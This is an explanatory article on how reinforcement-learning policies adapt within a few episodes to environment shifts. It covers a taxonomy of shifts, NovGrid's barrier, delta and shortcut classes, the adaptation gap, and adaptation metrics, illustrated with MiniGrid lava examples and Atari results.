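# Few-shot adaptation of reinforcement-learning policies to beneficial and harmful environment shifts

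## What is a trained policy, and what can change around it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Most training methods assume that the environment will stay the same, and a small physical change can make the policy fail. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm that pushed a box to its target in 86.7% of attempts. After they hid a weight in the box that shifted its centre of mass, the arm never succeeded. Few-shot adaptation means improving an agent's behaviour in such a changed environment within a handful of episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task.

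### The decision problem

Researchers usually write the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP with seven parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a distribution $P_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the length of an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

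For example, in Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small grid-world task in the open-source package MiniGrid, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. It has seven discrete actions, including turning left, moving forward and picking up an object, and it observes a seven-by-seven patch of cells. Our version adds a strip of lava, which other MiniGrid tasks contain. The state must include the agent's position and direction, where everything else is, whether the agent holds the key, whether the door is open and how many steps have passed, since the reward depends on the step count.

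MiniGrid pays nothing until the end. By the formula in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), while entering the lava or running out of time earns zero. With 100 steps allowed, an agent that arrives on its 20th step gets 0.82, and one that arrives on its 40th gets 0.64. The return is the total reward of the episode, with later rewards discounted:

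$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the 20-step route has a discounted return of about 0.68.

A value function gives the return to expect from a given point onwards. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The two fit together as

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')$$

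Under a good policy, standing at the locked door with the key has a higher value than standing there without it, and stepping into the lava has a $Q$ of zero. Because the equation includes both the transition probabilities and the rewards, value estimates learned in one environment can be wrong in another, often only in some states.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes three algorithms that recur throughout this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate $Q$. It samples past steps at random from a store and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one.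 Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts future states and rewards, and trains its policy on trajectories simulated with it.

All of them end with network weights, $\theta$, and a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Balloch notes that most deep-learning systems stop learning once they are in use.

### Five places where a shift can enter

"Distributional shift" has meant several incompatible things in reinforcement learning. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them out by taking apart a single step of interaction. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes action $a$, and then come the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of these variables into five factors. Two of the factors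 simplify, because neither the next state nor the reward depends on how the old state looked once the state and the action are given. What remains is

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

The factor $p(s)$ can change separately only at the start of an episode, because every later state is drawn from the transition factor. A shift here means a difference between the joint distributions before and after, under the same policy weights, so at least one factor must have changed.

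Wibowo and colleagues made one change of each kind to a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The table lists these changes alongside examples for the door-and-key grid.

| What changes | Factor | Example with key, door and lava | Change made by Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | The key lies in a different corner when the episode begins | The agent starts on the right side of the grid, not at the bottom |
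| Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | The agent's view comes out mirrored | The view slides by one cell along both axes |
| Execution of the policy | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | The same network runs at lower numerical precision, and near-ties between actions fall differently | Action scores are rounded to a fixed step size |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The yellow key no longer opens the door, and a blue one does | Obstacles that stood still move one cell per step |
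| Reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | Picking up the key earns 0.2 by itself | Rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 |

An environment shift is a change in how the environment starts, responds to actions, appears to the agent or gives rewards. Four of the five rows describe such changes. The other row, execution of the policy, covers faults in the agent itself, although their effect on the return may look much the same from outside.

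Which factor in the table a change belongs to depends on what counts as part of the state. Wibowo and colleagues treat a scene's fixed colours and layout as part of the initial state, so repainting the walls is an initial-state shift, while moving the camera is an observation shift. Noise that disturbs an action after the policy has chosen it counts as a change in the transition dynamics. Moving a goal square is an initial-state shift if the state includes the goal's position, but a change in the reward function if the state includes only the agent's own position. Much of the literature on learning to adapt would describe it as a reward change. Some changes affect two factors at once. In one version of NovGrid, Balloch's test environment that extends MiniGrid, stepping on lava at first loses the agent a point and ends the episode, but the lava later becomes safe to walk on, which changes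 both the transitions and the rewards. The factor also doesn't determine whether the best attainable return rises or falls, since a goal can move nearer or farther away.

Two changes can also mask each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that begins 70% of its episodes on the left, with a camera that shows the two sides correctly. Later it begins only 30% of them there, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it cannot detect either change from its first observations. It can detect a difference only after it moves and the image moves the wrong way.

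Published tests cover these possibilities unevenly. Wibowo and colleagues mapped eleven studies of robustness and adaptation onto their scheme and found none that changed the observation mechanism or the execution of the policy. They chose the studies as illustrations, not as a complete survey. Still, a claim that a method is "robust to distributional shift" may well rest on tests of the changes in only one or two rows of the table.

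### Learning changes the data too

Early in training, the agent in the grid wanders around the first room. A few thousand episodes later, it goes straight for the key, and most of its data come from beyond the door. The data look very different even though the grid has not changed. Wibowo and colleagues therefore compare the distributions at fixed weights, so that differences caused only by learning, which changes $\theta$, don't count as shifts.

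Movement inside the environment counts as a shift only when the rule behind it changes. Obstacles that always advance one cell per step keep producing new states without a shift. A shift occurs if they start moving randomly or two cells per step.

Some researchers use "shift" more broadly. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, "distributional shift" commonly means that the learned policy reaches situations that the data barely covers. The policy may then fail as badly as it would in a changed environment. The stricter usage, which covers only changes in the environment, is better here because those changes can alter the best attainable return, while an agent's own learning cannot. Under this usage, a fall in return during training is poor evidence of a shift, since unstable learning can cause the same fall.

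### When the change comes

The environment may change between training and deployment. For example, an agent trains where the yellow key opens the door and is then deployed where only the blue key does. Wibowo and colleagues call this the out-of-distribution regime. In their non-stationary regime, the environment changes while the agent is still interacting and learning, and a combined regime has both kinds of change. Their grid experiments are non-stationary, with the change coming after episode 250 of 400 and the agents learning throughout.

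*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) models a change during continued learning as an abrupt switch from one MDP to another, $[M_0, M_1]$. The two share their states, actions and discount factor but may differ in transitions and rewards. Balloch also works with sudden changes, and NovGrid introduces them without warning the agent. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that real environments can also drift slowly or return to an earlier condition.

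The timing of a change matters because it affects which episodes the agent has in memory. An agent deployed in the blue-key grid from the start still has expectations from training in its weights, but no recent episodes that contradict the new ones. If the locks change halfway through, its memory is full of episodes in which the yellow key worked. Run and Ding treat this as the central difficulty of changing environments. More experience usually means more evidence in a stable task, but after a change some of it is misleading, and the agent has to work out which part.

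### Three ways to respond

The simplest response to a shift is to run the policy frozen, relying only on what it learned in training. In the grid, a policy that learned to fetch the key nearest the door might still succeed after the colour change by luck. A policy that learned to fetch the yellow key would keep trying it in the lock until time ran out.

Some agents adapt without any change to their weights. Their policy takes a record of recent experience as input, so different experience can lead to different actions. The standard example is RL², in which a recurrent network (one with an internal memory) receives each state together with the previous action and reward, and keeps its memory from one episode to the next. A failed attempt with the yellow key changes this memory, so the network may then send the agent to the blue key. An agent can also adapt without weight changes by choosing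 among several stored policies based on how each performs. Papers often call the weights of such systems "frozen", but these are not frozen policies in the sense used above, because their behaviour still changes with experience.

The remaining response is to update the weights themselves. Run and Ding write the contrast between weight updates and adaptation through memory as

$$\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid o),\ \ \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau_{1:k}) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid o, C),\ \ \theta \text{ unchanged}$$

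where $\tau_{1:k}$ are the trajectories of $k$ episodes, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss computed on them, $\alpha$ is the size of the update and $C$ is the context, meaning the stored experience that the policy receives as input. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the left-hand form. So does MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains the starting weights in advance so that one or a few such updates go a long way.

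An update need not change the whole network. To repair their box-pushing robot, Suliga and colleagues inserted small correction modules into its world model and trained only those, leaving all the original weights unchanged. The modules were about 4.5% of the size of the model's predictor. This still counts as updating weights, because new data changes the numbers that determine the robot's behaviour.

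### The episode budget

In few-shot adaptation, the agent may use at most $k$ episodes in the shifted environment. The usage goes back to the original MAML paper, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), where $K$-shot reinforcement learning means adapting to a new task using $K$ runs of it and their rewards.

Researchers score those episodes in two ways. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the total return over the first $k$ episodes from the return on episode $k+1$ alone, after $k$ unscored episodes. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a long detour in the grid also leads to the goal without a key. One agent takes the detour in four episodes and earns 0.5 each time. Another earns nothing in two episodes of failed experiments with the keys, then earns 0.6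 and 0.8. The first agent has the higher total over four episodes, 2.0 to 1.4, but if only the fourth counts, the second agent scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5.

Beck and colleagues cover both cases with one objective, in which a trial has $H$ episodes and returns count only from episode $K$ onwards:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_K + G_{K+1} + \dots + G_{H-1} \,\right]$$

Here $G_h$ is the return of episode $h$, counting from zero, and the average is over tasks drawn from the training distribution and the episodes the agent plays in them. Their "shot" $K$ is the number of free episodes only, so when $K=0$ the agent still has to adapt, but every episode counts from the start.

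In zero-shot generalisation, the agent trains on one set of environments and is tested on another, with no period of fine-tuning or adaptation, as *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) specifies. A study can test a policy this way first and then test it again after adaptation. In *FADA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, a policy trained in simulation first runs unchanged under new physical conditions, and the researchers then use a small set of recordings from those conditions to improve it. Grigsby and colleagues explain that "zero-shot reinforcement learning", despite the similar name, usually means fitting an agent to a new objective with a large dataset of labelled rewards, without further training. An agent that needs such a dataset cannot be expected to do well on a first attempt with no data.

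The opposite extreme is retraining, either from scratch or from the old weights, on as much new data as needed. Balloch observes that a deployed system may perform badly in the changed environment while those data are being collected. Updating a policy during use can also be slow. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to an isolated change in its dynamics and around 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real vehicle. Beck and colleagues use "few-shot" for adaptation over a few episodes and "many-shot" for adaptation over hundreds or more.

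The amount of data in an episode varies, though. Suliga and colleagues allowed three episodes, which came to 24 camera frames on the real robot, and success with the weighted box rose from zero to 90%. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used three episodes, which supplied between 7.5 and 75 seconds of data, depending on the environment. Two methods with the same $k$ may therefore have learned from very different amounts of experience, so comparing them requires knowing the length of the episodes as well as their number.

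## When does a change add opportunity, and when does it add difficulty?

In the door-and-key grid, the agent can reach the goal sooner if the lava becomes safe to walk on, but the best route gets longer if the door starts to need a second key. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to classify "novelties", its term for sudden changes in how an environment works. The best solutions get longer after a barrier novelty, get shorter on average after a shortcut novelty, and stay the same length after a delta novelty.

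The classification assumes that the agent's goal, its rewards, the number of actions and the format of the observations stay fixed, although the effect of an action may change.

### The example changes in NovGrid

Balloch and colleagues provide eleven ready-made changes. They group them by class, by whether an object or an action changes, and by whether the change involves a single property or a relation between things. The door lock appears twice because it can change in either direction.

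| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, single property | An unlocked door becomes locked | The goal moves | A locked door becomes unlocked |
| Object, relation | The door needs two keys, not one | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Action, single property | Picking something up takes two commands, not one | The agent can handle only blue objects, not yellow ones | The agent can pick things up from two cells away |
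| Action, relation | Actions become unreliable | The agent's speed depends on whether it carries something | Each forward move covers two cells |

Locking the door forces the agent to fetch a key, so a policy that learned to walk straight through will probably fail. Requiring two keys also tends to make old policies fail, since they never learned to fetch the second. Unlocking a locked door makes the key unnecessary, but an agent that has stopped exploring may keep collecting it. Making lava harmless may open a route that avoids the door. Doubling the step length halves the number of commands needed to cross a straight stretch.

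Some of these classifications hold only for certain layouts. A goal that moves may end up nearer or farther away, so the change is a delta only if the new route is as long as the old one. The change in speed also depends on the layout. In Balloch and colleagues' example, the agent moves at twice its normal speed with empty hands and at half its normal speed while carrying something. If it makes $n$ forward moves to reach the key and $m$ more while holding it, the travel time changes from $n + m$ to $n/2 + 2m$, which is equal only when $n = 2m$. If the key is right beside the agent and far from the door, the task takes longer, so the change classified as a delta is actually a barrier.

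When actions are unreliable, a route has no fixed length, so "longer" has to mean longer on average. Unreliable actions can still be classed as a barrier. If an action sometimes fails or is replaced by another, the agent could have produced the same run deliberately with reliable actions, so the noise can't improve on the best result.

### The same distinction in returns

Route length works as a measure in a grid where the reward depends only on arriving and on how long that takes. For a video game or a robot arm, the return is more general. Let $G^*_{\text{old}}$ and $G^*_{\text{new}}$ be the best attainable returns before and after the shift, averaged over starting states and chance. Let $G^\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $G^\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the average returns of the frozen policy. The shift then produces two separate changes:

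$$\Delta^* = G^*_{\text{new}} - G^*_{\text{old}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_\pi = G^\pi_{\text{new}} - G^\pi_{\text{old}}$$

A shift is beneficial if $\Delta^*$ is positive and harmful if $\Delta^*$ is negative. It is neutral if the best behaviour changes but its return does not, as when a different key, equally far away, opens the door. These definitions depend only on the environment, not on how well the trained policy or any other agent performs in it.

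Other changes, such as new paint on the walls, don't alter the best behaviour. Balloch calls these "nuisance novelties" and points out that they can disrupt an adaptation method that reacts to every change, whether or not it matters.

The adaptation gap is the best attainable return after the shift minus the return that the agent gets there. For a frozen policy that is $G^*_{\text{new}} - G^\pi_{\text{new}}$. The old gap is the same difference before the shift, in other words how far the policy fell short of the best in the environment it was trained for. Writing each new return as the old one plus its change gives

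$$\text{new gap} = (G^*_{\text{old}} + \Delta^*) - (G^\pi_{\text{old}} + \Delta_\pi) = \text{old gap} + \Delta^* - \Delta_\pi$$

A gap can therefore open when the best return rises while the policy's return stays the same, or when the policy's return falls while the best return stays high.

The gap can't be negative, because no policy beats the best one, and this limits what the frozen policy can do:

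$$\Delta_\pi \le \text{old gap} + \Delta^*$$

If a policy was optimal before the shift, so that the old gap is zero, a harmful shift must lower its return by at least as much as it lowers the optimal return. A beneficial shift may raise the policy's return by up to $\Delta^*$, but it may also leave the return unchanged or lower it. This asymmetry follows from arithmetic and does not depend on how well a particular agent learns.

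$G^*_{\text{new}}$ is the return of a policy that already suits the changed environment, so an agent that must first find out what has changed may be unable to close the gap in its first episode, however well it learns.

### A route through lava

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Each episode has a limit of 100 steps and uses MiniGrid's usual reward, without discounting. A safe route using the key and the door takes 40 steps and yields 1 − 0.9 × 40/100 = 0.64. A route straight across the lava takes 10 steps and yields 0.91 if the agent survives. In every row, the policy was optimal before the change, so the old gap is zero.

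| Change | Best return | Frozen policy's return | $\Delta^*$ | $\Delta_\pi$ | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal lava becomes harmless | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.64 | +0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Harmless lava becomes lethal | 0.91 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0 | −0.27 | −0.91 | 0.64 |
| Only the key changes | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0 | 0 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| Picking up the key takes two commands | 0.64 → 0.631 | 0.64 → 0.631 | −0.009 | −0.009 | 0 |

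When the lava becomes harmless, the frozen policy keeps to the safe route and still earns 0.64, so a monitor that checks for falling returns would raise no alarm. The gap of 0.27 is entirely missed opportunity.

In the reverse case, the policy learned to walk across harmless lava, which now kills it. It loses 0.91. No agent could avoid 0.27 of that loss, but the policy could recover the other 0.64 by adapting to take the safe route. Balloch tests learning agents on a mirrored pair of lava changes like this one.

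The key change doesn't affect the best possible return, but the frozen policy now earns nothing. The gap between the two is 0.64, the same as after the lava became lethal, so you can't tell from its size which kind of shift caused it. Real agents also fail this way. When Balloch and colleagues swapped the keys on a trained PPO agent, its return dropped to about 0.05 above a random agent's.

In the last row, the shift is harmful but requires no adaptation. A policy without memory issues the pick-up command, receives the same observation because nothing has happened, and issues the command again. The extra step lowers its reward by 0.009, exactly as much as it lowers the optimal reward.

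Trained policies are seldom optimal, so a change can increase both a policy's score and its gap from the best possible return. Suppose a policy takes the safe route in nine episodes out of ten and walks into lethal lava in the tenth. It averages 0.576, which is 0.064 below the best possible return. Once the lava is harmless, the route through it also leads to the goal, say in 10 steps, and the average rises to 0.667. But the best possible return is now 0.91, so the gap grows to 0.243. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the agent had handled the change well.

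### When an easier task breaks the policy

The old policy can do worse after a change even when $\Delta^*$ is positive. Doubled step length is the clearest case among NovGrid's examples. Balloch and colleagues class it as a shortcut because the best route usually takes fewer commands, but they also expect the original policy to have a harder time controlling the agent. If the agent has to turn at the third cell, its second move now carries it to the fourth, and the policy may never have learned what to do from there.

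The "shortcut" label is questionable here. If every move covers exactly two cells, the agent can't reach cells at an odd distance along either axis unless an obstacle cuts a move short. In some layouts, this leaves no route to the goal.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across Atari video games. They altered values in the games' memory to create variations, most of them simpler than the original, and tested trained agents on these without further training. They also analysed scores from 128 people, who each practised one game and then played both the original and a variation. People's average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores fell steeply in most of the same variations.

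In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. With all the cars stopped, the average human score rose from about 18 to 36, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. The score of IMPALA, another learning algorithm, rose from 33 to 35. The scoring rule was the same in both versions, and people averaged more in the easier game than any of the tested agents had in the original, so the best attainable score very likely rose even though DQN and PPO did much worse.

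Two agents can respond very differently to the same change. In the shooting game StarGunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when some of the flying enemies held still, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. The best attainable score in each version is unknown, but it is the same for both agents, so the difference in how far they fall short of it equals the difference between their scores. That difference grew from about 30,000 to about 231,000 points.

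A change can be this damaging even if it doesn't affect the best behaviour. In Boxing, where a knockout is 100 points, PPO averaged 99 until Blüml and colleagues coloured its boxer red, and then it averaged −1. The best possible score was still 100, so the colour change widened PPO's average shortfall from about 1 point to about 101.

The Atari study measures ease by human scores, however, and an easier game does not necessarily offer a higher best return. In Kangaroo, the player climbs towards a lost joey while monkeys attack. When the monkeys and their coconuts were removed, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while PPO's fell from 13,525 to 0. Punching monkeys earns points, so removing them also removes a source of reward. The best attainable score may well have fallen, which would make this a harmful shift under the definition above. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in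 this game prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey, so some of PPO's loss was probably unavoidable. But people averaged 2,431 in the same version, so PPO's score was at least 2,431 points below the best attainable.

### What the labels depend on

Whether a shift is beneficial depends on the reward. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), a study of how users can help adapt a policy, gives the example of an agent trained to fetch apples for someone who would be happy with any fruit. The same change in the scene can matter under one of these rewards but not the other. In the lava grid, if the reward were 1 for reaching the goal at any time within the limit, the safe route and the lava route would both earn 1. Harmless lava would still be a shortcut by NovGrid's definition because it shortens the best route, but it would not increase the return.

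The size of the benefit also depends on the reward scale. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* explains that MiniGrid's step limit varies by task, with larger grids allowing more steps. *StructRL* (2026) uses a limit of 360 steps for a six-by-six version of Door Key. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) uses 640 for an eight-by-eight version, where an 18-step route earns 0.9747 and a 28-step route earns 0.9606. Crossing the lava saves 30 steps, which adds 0.27 to the return with a limit of 100, 0.075 with a limit of 360, and 0.042 with a limit of 640. A difference of 0.042 would be easy to mistake for noise in a plot of returns from 0 to 1.

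*Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replaces the usual reward formula with −1 per step and a bonus equal to the step limit for reaching the goal. It does this because the usual reward depends on how many steps have passed, which the agent can't see in the current picture of the grid. With the new formula, the lava route is worth 30 points more than the safe one whatever the step limit. The usual formula gives 0 both for dying in the lava and for running out of time, but with the new one, if lava still ended the episode, an agent that died on its fifth step would score −5 and one that ran out of time after 100 steps would score −100.

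Penalties affect the gap in the same way. In one version of NovGrid, entering lethal lava gives a reward of −1. A policy that walks into newly lethal lava then drops from 0.91 to −1, and its gap is 1.64, compared with 0.64 without the penalty. The harm from the shift is 0.27 in both versions.

Comparisons get even harder when the reward function changes. Doubling every positive reward would count as a beneficial shift, even though the agent could do nothing new. The reward change that Wibowo and colleagues made in their grid lowers the return for the same ten-move route from almost 10 to zero. To compare methods and shifts, they convert performance to a scale from 0 to 1 with fixed bounds for each task, or use the success rate. Neither makes a point of the old reward equivalent to a point of the new one. This problem affects only $\Delta^*$ and $\Delta_\pi$, which compare returns across the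 change. The new gap avoids it because both of its terms come from the environment after the shift.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Suppose that half the episodes begin on the left of a grid, 10 steps from the goal, and half on the right, 40 steps away. The goal then moves to the other side, which swaps the distances. The best average return is 0.775 before and after, so the shift counts as neutral, although the best return has fallen by 0.27 from the left and risen by 0.27 from the right. If 70% of the episodes begin on the left, the same move lowers the best average return from 0.829 to 0.721 and counts as harmful. Changing only the starting states can also change the best average return. For example, it rises if every episode starts nearer the goal, even though no new route has opened. Calculating the gap separately for each starting state is often more informative, and the same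 identity holds for each one.

Finally, computing $\Delta^*$ requires knowing the best attainable return. Balloch names the lack of a quantitative measure of change as a weakness of the three classes, and $\Delta^*$ is one such measure. In a small grid, a shortest-path search can compute it exactly. In an Atari game or on a real robot, researchers usually substitute the best score that any agent or person has reached, which may be too low. The error is most serious for beneficial shifts. If every agent in a study keeps to the safe route after the lava becomes harmless, the best observed return is still 0.64, and the change will appear neutral, with no gap.

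## How is an agent's response to a change measured?

When researchers change an environment partway through an experiment, they usually plot a learning curve, which shows the agent's return or success rate over time. Most measures of adaptation are based on how far the curve falls after the change, how soon it recovers and where it levels off. Calculating the adaptation gap also requires the best return attainable in the changed environment, which the common measures don't include.

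### NovGrid's four metrics

Balloch and colleagues built four measures into NovGrid and demonstrated them on a PPO agent whose door began to need a different key.

| Metric | Definition | Result for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | The frozen policy's return after the change, minus a random agent's | 0.0531 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | The return after learning from one episode in the changed environment | 0.22 |
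| Adaptive efficiency | The number of steps after the change until performance converges, meaning that it stops improving | About 300,000 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | The return after convergence, minus a random agent's | About 0.8 |

The agent trained in a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door. The key changed after 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, and the agent then learned for another 500,000 steps. A random agent earns nothing in this task, so the resilience of 0.0531 is the frozen policy's return.

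This agent does adapt, but slowly. At its training average of about 250 steps per episode, 300,000 steps would be about 1,200 episodes. Only the one-shot score fits a few-shot budget. Balloch and colleagues see some promise in that score, since 0.22 after a single update is four times the frozen policy's return. But under MiniGrid's reward formula, one test episode in which the agent reached the goal with 13% of its time left would also give 0.22. A one-shot score therefore means little without many test episodes.

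Balloch's later thesis redefines "resilience" as the agent's best performance before the change minus its performance afterwards without adaptation, so a high value, which was good under the earlier definition, is now bad. The definitions also differ when a shortcut opens, such as when lava becomes harmless. If the frozen policy keeps to its old route, the later definition gives a drop of zero, which looks perfect. Under the earlier definition, resilience may fall, because a random agent no longer dies in the lava and may earn more.

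A different weakness of adaptive efficiency is that an agent can converge quickly on a poor solution. The thesis defines it as the number of steps an agent takes to reach 95% of the maximum performance on the new task. When Balloch made the lava harmless, six of the eleven agents he tested tied at 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs, but two of those six did not consistently find the shortcut. The identical times suggest that these agents passed the threshold at the first check. That would happen if the old route already earned 95% of the maximum, or if the maximum was only the best performance each agent had reached.

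### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine several features of the learning curve into a single number, the shift adaptation score. They rescale the performance at each episode $t$ to a value $Z_t$ between 0 and 1, using the same bounds for every method and shift. They then average $Z_t$ over a window of $H_{\text{pre}}$ episodes before the shift to get $Z_{\text{pre}}$, and over a window of $H_{\text{post}}$ episodes after it to get $Z_{\text{post}}$.

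The next step adjusts the second mean for the agent's earlier level:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = (1 - w)\,Z_{\text{post}} + w\,Z_{\text{pre}}, \qquad w = \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}$$

This moves $Z_{\text{post}}$ towards $Z_{\text{pre}}$ by at most half the distance between them. An agent that fell from a high level therefore gets some credit for that level, and an agent that improved loses a little of its gain.

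Three more quantities describe the recovery. $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the performance at the last episode of the window. The recovery gain, $\Delta_{\text{rec}} = Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min}$, is how far the agent has climbed from its lowest point. The recovery time, $T_{\text{rec}}$, is the number of episodes from the shift until performance, having passed its lowest point, reaches a target that the researchers set in advance. It is zero if performance never falls below $Z_{\text{pre}}$ or never falls below the target. If the agent needs to recover but does not reach the target, $T_{\text{rec}}$ equals the whole window, $H_{\text{post}}$. The score is then

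$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\; Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{rec}})\,(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}$$

The numerator is the geometric mean of the adjusted average and the final performance. The denominator is a penalty for slow recovery. This penalty is largest when the agent has improved little from its lowest point and still performs badly at the end. An agent that performs perfectly throughout scores 1.

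Wibowo and colleagues applied the score to their grid experiment, in which each of the five changes came after episode 250 of 400. They compared DQN, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler relative of PPO. They measured performance by success rate, used windows of 50 and 150 episodes, and set the recovery target at 0.90. The table shows the mean scores over five runs.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
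|---|---|---|---|
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Execution of the policy | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

When the obstacles began to move, DQN's mean success rate fell from 0.958 to 0.804 but recovered to 0.912 by the end of the window. PPO's fell from 0.734 to 0.458 and ended at 0.404. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, DQN's rate dropped to 0.440, while PPO's rose slightly, from 0.733 to 0.756. Testing only one of these changes would therefore have given a misleading picture of which method adapts better.

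The scores varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between methods are small by comparison. For example, the three scores for a change in the policy's execution lie within 0.041 of each other, which is too close to rank them from five runs.

The framework reports the immediate impact of a shift separately, as the change in performance from the last episode before it to the first episode after it. In this experiment, the success rate was a moving average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one episode could change it by at most 0.02. DQN's immediate impact under the initial-state shift was −0.020. This small drop is the largest possible, so the first episode after the shift must have failed in all five runs. Smoothing also means that the first 49 values after the shift still include episodes from before it, which would obscure performance in the first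 few episodes, the ones that matter most in a study of few-shot adaptation.

### Testing the measures on a shortcut

All of Wibowo and colleagues' shifts lowered performance relative to runs without a shift. The lava grid shows how the same measures work when a change creates an opportunity. An agent earns 0.64 on the safe route and 0.91 on the lava route when the lava is harmless. After the lava becomes harmless, one agent might keep to the safe route, while another might take the lava route from the first episode. A third agent, used to crossing harmless lava, might switch to the safe route as soon as the lava becomes lethal.

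The comparison also includes the transfer area under the curve, a measure from Balloch's thesis. It is the average of the agent's final return before the change and its mean return while adapting.

| Measure | Lava becomes harmless, agent keeps to the safe route | Lava becomes harmless, agent crosses it at once | Lava becomes lethal, agent avoids it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after the change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
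| Shift adaptation score, from success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift adaptation score, from return | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Transfer area under the curve | 0.64 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Adaptation gap | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

When the measure is success rate, the agent that ignores the shortcut gets a perfect score, because it reached the goal every time before the change and still does. No formula based on success rate alone can distinguish the first two agents, because their success rates are identical.

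Their returns do differ, at 0.64 and 0.90. But the third agent, which responded as well as any agent could, scores only 0.50, less than the one that missed the shortcut. Its return fell from 0.91 to 0.64 because the environment got worse. The formula counts this as a failure to recover because the target is 0.90, which no policy can now reach. A target of 0.60 would remove the penalty and raise the score to 0.67, but choosing it requires some idea of what return is still possible.

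The same problem appears in a real experiment in *NovelGym* (2024), a grid world inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. Its beneficial change adds a chest containing all the ingredients. The PPO agents' success rate stayed at or near 100%, so the measured impact of the change was about zero. Their "time to adapt" was exactly 24,000 steps in every run because they had no lost performance to regain and trained for a fixed period.

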